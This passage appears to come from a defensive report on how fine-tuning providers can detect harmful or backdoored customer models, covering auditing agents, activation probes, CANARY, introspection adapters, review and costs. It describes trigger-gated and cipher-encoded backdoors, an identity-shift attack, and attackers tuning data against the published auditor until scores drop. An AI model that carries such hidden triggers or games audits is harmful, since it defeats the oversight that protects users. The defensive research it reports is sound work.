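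Standard tests work best on models that misbehave with everyone, but some harmful models behave well until a user gives them a particular instruction or writes in a particular code. In one of Egler and colleagues' audits, a model gave harmful answers to only 0.67% of a set of harmful requests under an ordinary instruction, but to 31% when the agent used the instruction from the training data. The researchers trained all their harmful models through OpenAI's service and say the models evaded existing defences.

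Providers should therefore base some of the tests on the customer's data, for example by reusing its instructions, language and format. Repeating the tests also makes sense when a score is close to the threshold, since chance can affect it.

The agency's model passes the standard tests in English. When the provider translates the test requests into Kashmiri, the model answers some that it should refuse, though most of those answers are too muddled to help anyone.

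### What an auditing agent can find

Auditing agents can make these tailored tests without a person designing each one. The agent in Egler and colleagues' main experiments was Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions but no special training. It had six tools:

- view the dataset one example at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model, which reads it in blocks of 100 examples
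- send a prompt to both the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- run the same benchmark with changes suggested by the dataset, such as adding its instructions
- write and run short Python programs

The agent chose which tools to use and in what order, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserved 9 and 10 for severe and systematic failures. They also told it to consider whether harmful answers were specific enough to be useful and whether the bad behaviour was confined to one subject.

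The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful models. Two relied on special instructions, two on encoded text, and one on a few harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones. Two had learned from insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, and one of these misbehaved only after a trigger. The eighth had learned bad behaviour from data that looked unrelated to it.

The five harmless models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, a dataset on proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and insecure code intended for teaching. The researchers audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, so each result for a single agent comes from 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

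| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, queries and benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, queries and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
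| Dataset, queries and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, queries, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, with the adapted benchmark replacing the plain one | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Ten pooled audits, dataset and queries | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

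#### One false alarm

In the best result at a 1% false positive rate, the agent flagged harmful models in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and a harmless model in 1 of 100. Raising the cut-off from 9 to 10 would have avoided that false alarm but reduced the detection rate to 6.2%.

The row above shows how fragile these numbers are. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 4.2% of harmful models without Python and 56.2% with it, but at a 5% false positive rate the two versions perform almost identically. The version without Python probably just happened to give very high scores to a few more audits of harmless models.

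The researchers had one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, but they audited only five models, 20 times each. Even if the audits had covered 100 different harmless jobs, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the actual uncertainty is greater. A provider with thousands of customers would also meet many kinds of harmless job that the study didn't include.

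The share of harmful jobs in the queue also affects how likely a high-scoring job is to be harmful. Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful. At a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, only about 5% of flagged jobs would be harmful. If sorting produced a smaller group in which one job in 20 was harmful, that figure would rise to about 75% for the group. Good sorting could therefore help more than a modest improvement to the agent, although nobody has shown that the proposed signals can sort jobs this well.

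#### Pooling ten audits

The agent can reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because it reads different examples each time. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten separate audits and gave the conclusions to a main agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving a final score.

With only dataset inspection and model queries, pooling raised detection from 20.3% to 50.7% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 5.6% to 49.4% at 0%. This result looks more dependable than the one with all tools because, unlike that one, it barely drops when no false positives are allowed. The researchers didn't test pooling with all tools, which might do better or might just find more faults in harmless models.

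Claude, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 2.5 72B were each tested as the auditor in single audits with the same two tools. At a 1% false positive rate, o3 detected 16.6% of the harmful models, somewhat less than Claude. Qwen gave harmless models suitably low scores but couldn't elicit the harmful models' behaviour. All three auditors date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

#### What the agent caught and what it got wrong

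With all its tools, the agent caught every kind of harmful model at least some of the time. It worked out both codes from examples in the data, wrote requests in them and decoded the answers. The summary tool helped it find the few harmful examples in a large dataset. It did worst on the model whose training data looked unrelated to its bad behaviour. When it flagged this model, it often suspected a different kind of attack.

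Some false alarms were reasonable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful or coherent. In one audit, the Alpaca model listed ways to destroy property after the agent disguised the request, while the base model recognized the disguise and refused. The researchers count a high score for these models as an error because nobody meant to make them harmful, but a provider might still want to know about the weakness before releasing the model. Other alarms were mistaken, such as when the agent treated the protein dataset as false medical information.

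An agent would be more useful if it gave two scores, one for signs of a harmful purpose and one for harmful behaviour. A high behaviour score with no sign of a harmful purpose would then lead to a conversation with the customer instead of a suspension.

All 13 models in the study came from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether an agent can find a harmful grader in a reinforcement job. The researchers also assumed that the base model was safe, so if a customer starts from an earlier fine-tuned model, the provider should compare the result with its own original model.

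Attackers could also design data to confuse the agent. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed. They don't consider the agent ready for production.

In the invented case, the agent gives the agency's model an 8 for answering harmful requests in Kashmiri. The score is below the study's cut-off of 9, but the sorting rule still sends the job to a person.

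### Reading the model's internals

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Software can check these for signs of harm, even when the model's answers show nothing suspicious. Outside auditors often can't see the activations, but a provider has the weights and can record activations at any time.

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate the chance that a request is harmful. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's activations with those of its base model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. All three methods are still at the research stage.

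| Method | Models tested | Harm tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (Youstra and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | Encoded harmful requests, seven codes | 96.8–100% detection |
| CANARY (Parekh) | Four models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters | Harmful medical advice in 1–20% of the training data | AUROC of 1.000 on the main model, about 0.82 on the weakest |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Nine models trained to answer encoded harmful requests | Correct description in 57.8% of attempts |

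Each experiment used different models and a different measure of success, so these results don't show how the methods rank or whether any of them beats the auditing agent.

#### Probes

Youstra and colleagues trained their probe on activations from several fine-tuned models, both harmless and harmful. This helped it work on codes it hadn't seen, including one from an unfamiliar family. The probe was much less effective when they trained it only on plain text. OpenAI's moderation model detected at most 0.2% of the same encoded requests. Another language model caught every request in five of the seven codes but only 46% in the code where it did worst.

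The probe examines requests to a finished model, so its accuracy isn't a detection rate for fine-tuning jobs. Before release, a provider would have to supply the right test requests itself, perhaps with help from an auditing agent that had worked out the code. After release, the probe could monitor real requests. The researchers didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it.

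They also suggest using two cut-offs, which would suit a review queue. Cases that score above the higher cut-off are rejected, and those that score between the two are sent for review. With an unproven detector, it would be safer to have a person review both groups.

Other researchers use probes outside job review. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) adjusts training using a probe that predicts harmful intent before the model starts its answer, with an AUROC above 0.9. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers probes that monitor for misuse. Probes can take less compute than text classifiers because they reuse the model's activations instead of running another language model over the whole answer.

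#### CANARY

CANARY gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same 10 to 30 prompts and records their activations partway through processing. It then subtracts one set from the other. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the difference into separate features, and the software removes those that mainly reflect writing style. The score is the squared size of what remains:

S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

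Here x is a prompt and Δĥ(x) is the filtered difference. Neither model has to generate an answer. The provider needs a trusted base model and scores from a harmless fine-tune for comparison, but it doesn't need labelled examples of harm.

Parekh claims in the abstract that detection is perfect across four models when just 1% of the training data is harmful, but the tests at 1% used only Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model. With 5% harmful data, detection reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on three of the four models. It reached only about 0.82 on SmolLM2-1.7B, whose scores varied much more even after harmless training. On the Qwen model, LoRA training reduced the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86, which matters to providers because LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune large models.

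Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful data assumes that the gap between harmful and harmless models grows in proportion to that share, but the gap was nearly as large at 1% harmful data as at 20%. Parekh says the formula gives a limit of about 0.3% for the Qwen model but doesn't state the AUROC used. With Parekh's other values and an AUROC of 0.95, the formula gives about 5.5%.

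CANARY passed one useful control, in which harmless training on a legal persona or on random text didn't raise the score. But every harmful dataset in the main tests contained bad medical advice, and the prompts were also medical. A provider reviewing the Kashmiri job wouldn't know which subject to ask about. Parekh hasn't tested the method on models with 70 billion or more parameters and calls this the most important open problem.

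An auditor may not always need the activations. When Parekh tried to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as CANARY, with an AUROC of 0.96 for both. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses output probabilities to look for the poisoned task. The auditor doesn't need the training data or the weights, but the list of tasks to check must include the poisoned one.

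#### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA add-on that makes these copies describe their behaviour when asked. Once it is trained, a provider can attach it to every new model built from that base, which suits a service that offers a few base models to many customers.

A test of the add-on used nine models that behaved normally in plain text but answered encoded harmful requests. Software reduced each model's answers to five guesses about what it had learned. The correct behaviour was among the five 57.8% of the time on average, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The add-on revealed that a model would answer harmful requests, but its output never mentioned the encoding, so a reviewer would still have to find the encoding in the data.

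This test included only harmful models, so it gives no false positive rate. Another experiment, on detecting models that deliberately perform badly on tests, suggests that false alarms could be common. The add-on described such behaviour in 33% of answers from two models that did this, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. A reviewer can use these descriptions as leads, but shouldn't reject a job because of them alone.

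### Passing a case to a person

A person should review any job that has three or more sorting signals, gets a 9 or 10 from the auditing agent, or produces conflicting test results. A person should also review the case before the provider rejects a model for a suspected harmful purpose. OpenAI and Microsoft automatically block models that fail a fixed test, which is reasonable because the customer can change the data and try again. An accusation of deliberate harm is more serious, and an agent's score is too unreliable to support it.

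The reviewer needs the signature result, the provenance record, the differences from earlier jobs, the flagged examples and the agent's full transcript. The transcript is more useful than the score because the reviewer can send the same prompts to the model again. If the model doesn't repeat the harmful answers, or the base model gives them too, the fine-tuning may not have caused them. Egler and colleagues didn't test how well people can use these transcripts to judge jobs.

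The reviewer should read the data before reading the agent's conclusion, since a confident explanation can make ordinary examples look suspicious. The provider may need an outside expert when the data is in an unfamiliar language or covers a specialized subject. The provider should tell customers in advance that this can happen and show the expert only the examples needed for the decision.

If a missing signature might mean stolen credentials, the provider should contact the responsible person through a phone number or address that was already on file. It can't rely on contact details added shortly before the job, because a thief could have entered them.

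On Monday, the reviewer calls the agency's responsible person, who knows about the job and says a new employee sent it before getting a signing key and copied the learning rate from an online tutorial. The responsible person also says a contractor collected the other 4,000 examples from a public travel forum. These explanations are plausible, but the reviewer still asks for a signed manifest and the contractor's original file.

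### Approve, restrict, hold or reject

OpenAI's and Microsoft's checks only pass or fail a model. With two more outcomes, a provider could handle doubtful jobs without treating the customer as an attacker.

| Outcome | When to use it | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The model passes its tests and nobody has an unanswered question | It goes live, and the provider keeps the test results |
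| Restrict | The purpose is harmless but some risk remains | Only named projects can call it, and nobody can use it as the base for another job |
| Hold | The customer could answer a question or fix a fault | It stays offline until a stated deadline |
| Reject | A reviewer finds good evidence of a harmful purpose, or the customer won't fix a serious fault | It never goes live, and the provider keeps the data's digest in case the file returns |

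A restriction has to address the risk the reviewer found. Limiting a model to one project helps if the main worry is that strangers will misuse it, but not if the customer's own staff might. The provider could also filter the model's answers or repeat its tests after a month. Each restriction needs an end date or a condition for removing it. Otherwise, it could stay in place after people have forgotten the reason for it.

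A hold also needs a deadline. If the customer doesn't reply by then, the provider can cancel the job without recording it as harmful, since a missed email isn't evidence of an attack. Rejection shouldn't automatically lead to suspension, because an honest customer may have used poisoned data. The provider could invite that customer to submit a clean version.

The reviewer puts the translation agency's model on hold. The contractor's file matches 3,900 of the unexplained examples, and the agency removes the other 100 because nobody knows where they came from. The agency also returns to its usual learning rate and adds harmful requests in Kashmiri with suitable refusals, since adding a few safety examples restored refusals in earlier research. Because the data has changed, the agency submits a new job, this time with a signature.

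The new model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in both languages, and the auditing agent gives it a 3. The reviewer approves it only for the agency's tourism project, with another test in 30 days, because the provider still has little experience testing models in Kashmiri.

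## What the controls cost providers and developers

The translation agency had to train its model twice, and the provider ran two audits and paid a reviewer, although nobody had done anything wrong. The number of honest customers who go through this each month depends on the false positive rate and on how many jobs the provider reviews.

### Ten thousand jobs a month

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and 10 of them are harmful. The number of harmful jobs is a guess. The total is also invented, but it is plausible, because OpenAI said in April 2024 that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models since its service opened the previous August, which is at least 25,000 a month.

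The provider runs an auditing agent on every job, and the agent does as well as the best single-agent setup at a 1% false positive rate in Egler and colleagues' study, which flagged 56.2% of harmful jobs:

10 × 0.562 ≈ 5.6 harmful jobs flagged

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless jobs flagged

More than four harmful jobs get past the agent.

Now suppose that 8,000 of the jobs come from trusted submitters, and the provider exempts these from the agent but still applies its content filter and tests the finished models. If one exempt job is harmful, the other 2,000 jobs include nine harmful ones. The agent flags about 5.1 of those and about 20 harmless jobs. The provider catches about one fewer harmful job every two months and spares 80 honest customers a review each month. One flagged job in five is now harmful instead of one in 19, so reviewers have more reason to read each case carefully.

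The exemption works only if the provider trusts the right people. If three harmful jobs are in the exempt group, the agent flags only 3.9 harmful jobs a month, with the same number of false alarms. Attackers could get harmful jobs into that group by stealing trusted accounts.

| Policy | Jobs audited | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmful jobs missed | Harmless jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 100 |
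| Exempt 8,000 jobs, one harmful | 2,000 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 20 |
| Exempt 8,000 jobs, three harmful | 2,000 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 20 |
| Same, plus random audits of 1 exempt job in 50 | 2,160 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 22 |
| Same, plus random audits of 1 exempt job in 4 | 4,000 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 40 |

Random audits of the exempt group catch few harmful jobs. If the provider audits one exempt job in 50, it can expect to flag a harmful one about every two and a half years. Auditing one in four would flag a harmful job roughly every ten weeks, but would add 20 false alarms a month.

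The audits can also show whether the trusted group deserves its exemption, but again only if the provider runs enough of them. Over a year, auditing one in four exempt jobs would flag about five harmful jobs if three arrive each month, and one or two if one arrives each month. Auditing one in 50 would probably flag none in either case, so the provider would learn almost nothing from a clean record.

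The provider has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each additional harmful job it catches. Auditing the whole exempt group would produce about 142 false alarms per harmful job flagged if the group contains one harmful job a month, and about 47 if it contains three. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a base model that could help somebody make a weapon, but is hard to justify for a small, old model that answers customer emails.

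All of this assumes that the agent works equally well on both groups. Trusted customers in medicine or security may have unusual but harmless data, and exempting them would then prevent more false alarms than the table shows.

### The price of an audit

An audit by a single agent cost Egler and colleagues about $1 and took several minutes, while their average fine-tuning job on OpenAI's service cost $120. But the $1 audit used a weaker setup than the one in the table. The agent could only read the dataset and prompt the two models, and it detected 20.3% of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate. In the invented case, the provider would pay about $10,000 a month to flag two of the ten harmful jobs, with the same 100 false alarms.

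Egler and colleagues don't give a price for the agent with all the tools, but they say the benchmark and the dataset summary raise the cost. Pooling ten of the cheap audits would cost at least $10 a job, plus the cost of the main agent's own investigation, for a total of more than $100,000 a month. That would raise detection to 50.7%, or about five of the ten harmful jobs.

The $120 average comes from the researchers' own experiments, and many customers' jobs are much cheaper. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives a launch price of $25 per million training tokens. At that price, three passes through 50 examples of 200 tokens each would cost 75 cents, less than the cheapest audit. Qi and colleagues' work suggests that skipping the audit for such small jobs would be a mistake. In one of their attacks, which Egler and colleagues reproduced, ten examples that gave the model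 a new, obedient identity were enough to make it answer harmful requests, though none of the examples looked harmful.

The most capable model isn't always usable as an auditor. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 partly because the safeguards on the larger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to work with coded text or material about chemical and biological weapons. A provider that buys its auditing model from another company may need special access to it.

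Staff time could easily cost more than the audits. If a reviewer needs two hours for each flagged job, which is another guess, auditing everything would take about 211 hours a month, more than one full-time reviewer works. With the 8,000 exemptions, it would take about 50 hours.

### Bans and new identities

A provider that catches an attacker can close the account, but this matters little if the attacker can open another one in five minutes. Suppose every attempt has the same chance d of detection, each detection leads to a ban, and the attacker keeps trying until a job gets through. On average, the attacker needs

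N = 1 / (1 − d)

identities. The prices below are invented.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Identities needed on average | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.3% | 1.25 | $13 | $1,255 |
| 56.2% | 2.28 | $23 | $2,283 |
| 90% | 10 | $100 | $10,000 |

A higher price for a new identity multiplies the deterrent effect of detection, but honest newcomers pay it too. At a 56.2% detection rate, an attacker pays only a little over twice as much as an honest customer who needs one identity, so a strict identity check mostly burdens honest customers. At 90%, the attacker pays ten times as much, so the check is much easier to justify.

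A refundable deposit might better separate honest customers from those who intend misuse. The provider would return it after a year without confirmed misuse, so an honest customer would lose only the use of the money during that time. The deposit would still exclude people who can't spare the cash, and a thief could pay it with a stolen card. No fine-tuning service appears to use deposits this way.

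The formula also assumes that a detection rate averaged over many kinds of attack predicts what happens when one person tries repeatedly, which is almost certainly false. Suppose half of all attackers use a method that the agent always catches and the other half use one that it catches 12.4% of the time. The average is still 56.2%, but the first group never succeeds and the second needs only 1.14 identities on average. Making identities more expensive would then barely affect the attackers who get through.

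Real detection rates are uneven too, and Egler and colleagues didn't test an attacker who learns from a ban and changes the data. They also published their agent, so an attacker could run it on a dataset before submitting, using a similar model for practice, and keep editing the data until the score drops. Providers that adopt the agent should therefore change its instructions and tools, and keep the changes private.

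Wrongful bans also do more harm when providers make identities hard to replace. An honest customer who can verify only one organization, as OpenAI's rules require, can't start again under another name. Providers with such restrictions therefore need a good appeals process more than those that let anybody sign up.

### Delay

An audit that takes several minutes adds little delay to a job that may wait in a queue anyway. Human review causes the long delays, which can grow quickly when a provider has slightly too few reviewers. In the invented case, auditing everything creates 211 hours of review a month. One reviewer working 160 hours a month would fall 51 hours further behind each month, and after half a year a newly flagged job would wait almost two months. With the exemptions, the same reviewer would have plenty of spare time, and most customers would probably hear back within a day or two.

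Delay does the most harm to developers who learn by trial and error. A team that trains a model, tests it, fixes the data and trains again may run ten jobs in a week. If the provider holds each new version of the data until somebody has read it, the team will give up or change as little as possible between versions, even when the data needs a larger repair. The provider could reduce this harm by reviewing the first version thoroughly and then only the changes, as long as it still tests every finished model.

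### Rejections without a reason

In the hypothetical case, a customer who submits one harmless job a month would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because the agent in the study repeatedly gave high scores to a harmless protein dataset. A biotech company might have nearly every job falsely flagged, while an online shop never does.

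Two threads on OpenAI's developer forum illustrate what a rejection can be like for the customer, though these anecdotes don't show how often this happens. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer checked every line of a training file with OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged almost nothing, but the fine-tuning service still blocked the file. According to the error message, the file either contained too many examples that broke OpenAI's policies or was intended to produce outputs that did. The developer couldn't tell which reason applied, and so didn't know whether to remove a few examples or abandon the project.

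In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer's model failed OpenAI's final tests. To find out why, the developer trained another model on an older dataset that had already passed, with the same seed and settings, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. If so, the fault was probably in OpenAI's system, and the developer had run a second training job to look for it in the data.

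A provider could tell customers which of the two reasons applied and roughly how many examples were involved without giving much help to attackers. It could also let customers run the real filter on a file before submitting a job, with a limit on the number of tries. Someone with fifty accounts would get fifty times as many tries, which is another problem with cheap identities.

### Confidential data

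Review creates more copies of the training data and exposes it to more readers, although the provider would receive the data anyway. The auditing agent's transcript can also quote whatever looked suspicious. For the insurer, that could mean someone's medical claim remains in an audit log long after the provider has deleted the training file.

Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to audit models trained through OpenAI. This is fine for research data, but a commercial provider that did the same with customers' files could be sending them to a competitor. In 2024, OpenAI promised its fine-tuning customers that it would never share their data or use it to train other models. A provider that made such a promise would have to run the auditor on its own systems or ask customers to agree to different terms.

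Such a promise is harder to make when people review the data, especially if a job needs an outside translator or doctor. Some hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept human review at all. The provider could offer them a service in which only software reads the data, with stricter tests of the finished model and no access to the most capable base models. Exempting trusted customers from audits also protects their data, but each random audit reduces that protection.

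### ID documents and people without them

Identity checks create a different privacy problem, because the employee who supplies a passport and selfie takes a personal risk for the employer's benefit. If the records are stolen, the employee can't replace their facial data as they could a password. OpenAI's limit of one account or organization per person may also still apply when the employee changes jobs. Where the risk is low, it would be fairer to verify the company without requiring anyone's passport.

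Approval takes a fixed amount of work, which burdens small firms most. Suppose it takes ten hours to gather company records, name a responsible person, set up security keys and read the contract. An insurer that submits forty jobs a year spends 15 minutes per job on this. A two-person start-up with one job spends more than a working day, and it may not have a lawyer to read the contract.

Independent researchers may have no organization to verify, but the provider could accept a university or an established researcher as their sponsor. The controls can also block researchers who study harmful fine-tuning, because their jobs really are harmful. Egler and colleagues trained eight harmful models through OpenAI's service, and a better detector would have blocked more of their work. The provider could give such researchers their own allowlist entries, letting them train harmful models that only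 they can call and that the provider deletes after the study.

People in countries that a provider doesn't support can't qualify even with perfect documents. Location is weak evidence of what someone wants to do with a model, although the provider may have legal reasons for the restriction. Figures on how many legitimate developers these rules exclude are hard to find. OpenAI restricted access much less in 2024, when developers on every paid tier could fine-tune GPT-4o and the company relied on automated safety tests and usage monitoring.

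False alarms could add to the exclusion. If other languages with little training data trigger false alarms as Kashmiri did in the auditing study, people who build models for those languages may face more reviews than people who work in English.

### OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

Some developers are losing access because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, which has nothing to do with their identity or their data. A notice dated October 2026 means the service effectively ends sooner for many customers.

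| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never run a fine-tuning job can no longer create one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini models |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
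| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including fine-tuned versions |

Fine-tuned models shut down with their base models, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January can use the result for nine days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January shutdowns in early December.

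OpenAI told developers by email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it. The email, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same words. OpenAI's public notices give the timetable but no reason.

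There is no good evidence that safety was the motive. The quoted email doesn't mention it. The January shutdowns came with three months' notice, although OpenAI normally gives at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI doesn't say why the notice was shorter. Two forum users guess at other reasons. One, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspects that OpenAI wants to save money, and the other, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, blames a shortage of computing power.

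Some customers doubt that prompting can replace their fine-tuned models. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model reports that prompts and retrieved documents don't produce a consistent personality. This is one person's experience, and the user may not have tried the newest models.

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists no replacement for the service up to early August, and the company's November timetable still ends job creation in January. Other providers remain open:

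- davevoutila announced that Microsoft would keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers until at least the end of September 2026 and host the results until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, hosting continues for a year after training ends.
- Google offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude, when Sawers wrote in May 2026.
- Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that was still adding models and features in October.
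- Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised and reinforcement training of open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a public preview of a similar service.
- Crusoe, a cloud company, launched one in July. It returns the finished weights to the customer, who can run them anywhere, as Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) reported.

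Letting customers download their weights changes which controls are useful. OpenAI can monitor how customers use a fine-tuned model and switch it off later. Crusoe can do neither once its customers have downloaded their weights, so it has to run any tests beforehand.

### Abusers can use open-weight models

Crusoe's customers could also have downloaded the base model and trained it themselves. One objection to the controls is therefore that a hosted service shouldn't make honest customers sign their submissions, explain them and wait for review if anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model at home.

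If a company hosts only open-weight models, an attacker can fine-tune the same models on rented hardware. The company's checks may stop a lazy attacker who doesn't want to rent hardware or learn the software, but they would delay a determined one by perhaps a few days. Passport checks for every customer would be hard to defend on that basis.

The best model that customers can fine-tune may be much weaker than the best model a company sells. That would weaken the usual reply that hosted models may be more capable than open ones, so removing their safeguards could do more damage. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that only the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini were left to train, all of them released in 2025. OpenAI now recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, the successor to GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the version OpenAI aimed at efficient, high-volume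 work. That suggests GPT-4.1 is a long way behind OpenAI's best models, and an attacker might well do better with a recent open model.

Companies that sell training for open models have a commercial interest in saying that these models are catching up. Snowflake calls them "increasingly competitive with frontier models", and a Crusoe executive told Help Net Security that they had passed the necessary standard of quality. Neither claim is about dangerous tasks. A useful comparison would remove the safeguards from the best open model and the best hosted model that customers can train, then measure how much each helps with a task such as a cyberattack. Strict identity checks on the hosted model add little protection if the open model does as well. If the hosted model is clearly better, the case for checking who trains it is much stronger, and Microsoft's invitation-only access to GPT-5 fine-tuning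 looks sensible. Even then, the case weakens over time, because open models improve while an old hosted model stays the same.

The objection also applies only to customers who want a harmful model. Open weights don't help a thief who wants to tamper with the insurer's claims sorter, or an insider who wants the insurer to deploy a model with a hidden flaw. They also don't help an honest company whose harmless data has weakened a model's refusals. Signing, provenance records and tests of the finished model are still useful in these cases.

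This is especially true inside companies that train their own models. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize, who thinks a few companies with their own experts and hardware are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts and software around the model. If Voss is right, a growing share of fine-tuning will happen where staff can sign jobs easily and where the main worries are insiders, mistakes and stolen accounts.

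### Choosing controls

The table assumes a small host that trains open-weight models and lets customers download them, a large provider that also trains models with private weights, and a company team that trains models for its own use. The limits and deadlines are judgements, not results from experiments.

| Control | Small host | Large provider | Internal team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Payment method and account history; no passport by default | Stricter checks for more capable models, with a route for individuals and researchers | Work accounts with narrow roles |
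| Signing | Optional | A setting that customers can require for their whole account | Required for every job |
| Provenance record | Digests of the data, settings, base model and result | The same, with an index for tracing later models and questions about unexplained data | Full record, including how staff prepared the data |
| Data screening | Automatic filter on every job | Automatic filter on every job, with a limited number of trial runs | Automatic filter, and a colleague reads new kinds of data |
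| Auditing agent | Unusual jobs and a small random sample | All jobs from untrusted submitters and a larger sample of trusted ones | Jobs with new data, graders or base models |
| Tests of the finished model | Before the customer can download it | Before release, with repeat tests for restricted models | Before release, using the team's own tasks as well as safety tests |
| Human review | One trained person with a few hours a week | Enough staff to answer most cases within two days | Somebody who didn't prepare the job |
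| Appeals | A written reply within a week | A different reviewer and a published deadline | A manager outside the project |
| Cost to watch | Staff time | Honest customers held or rejected | Slower experiments |
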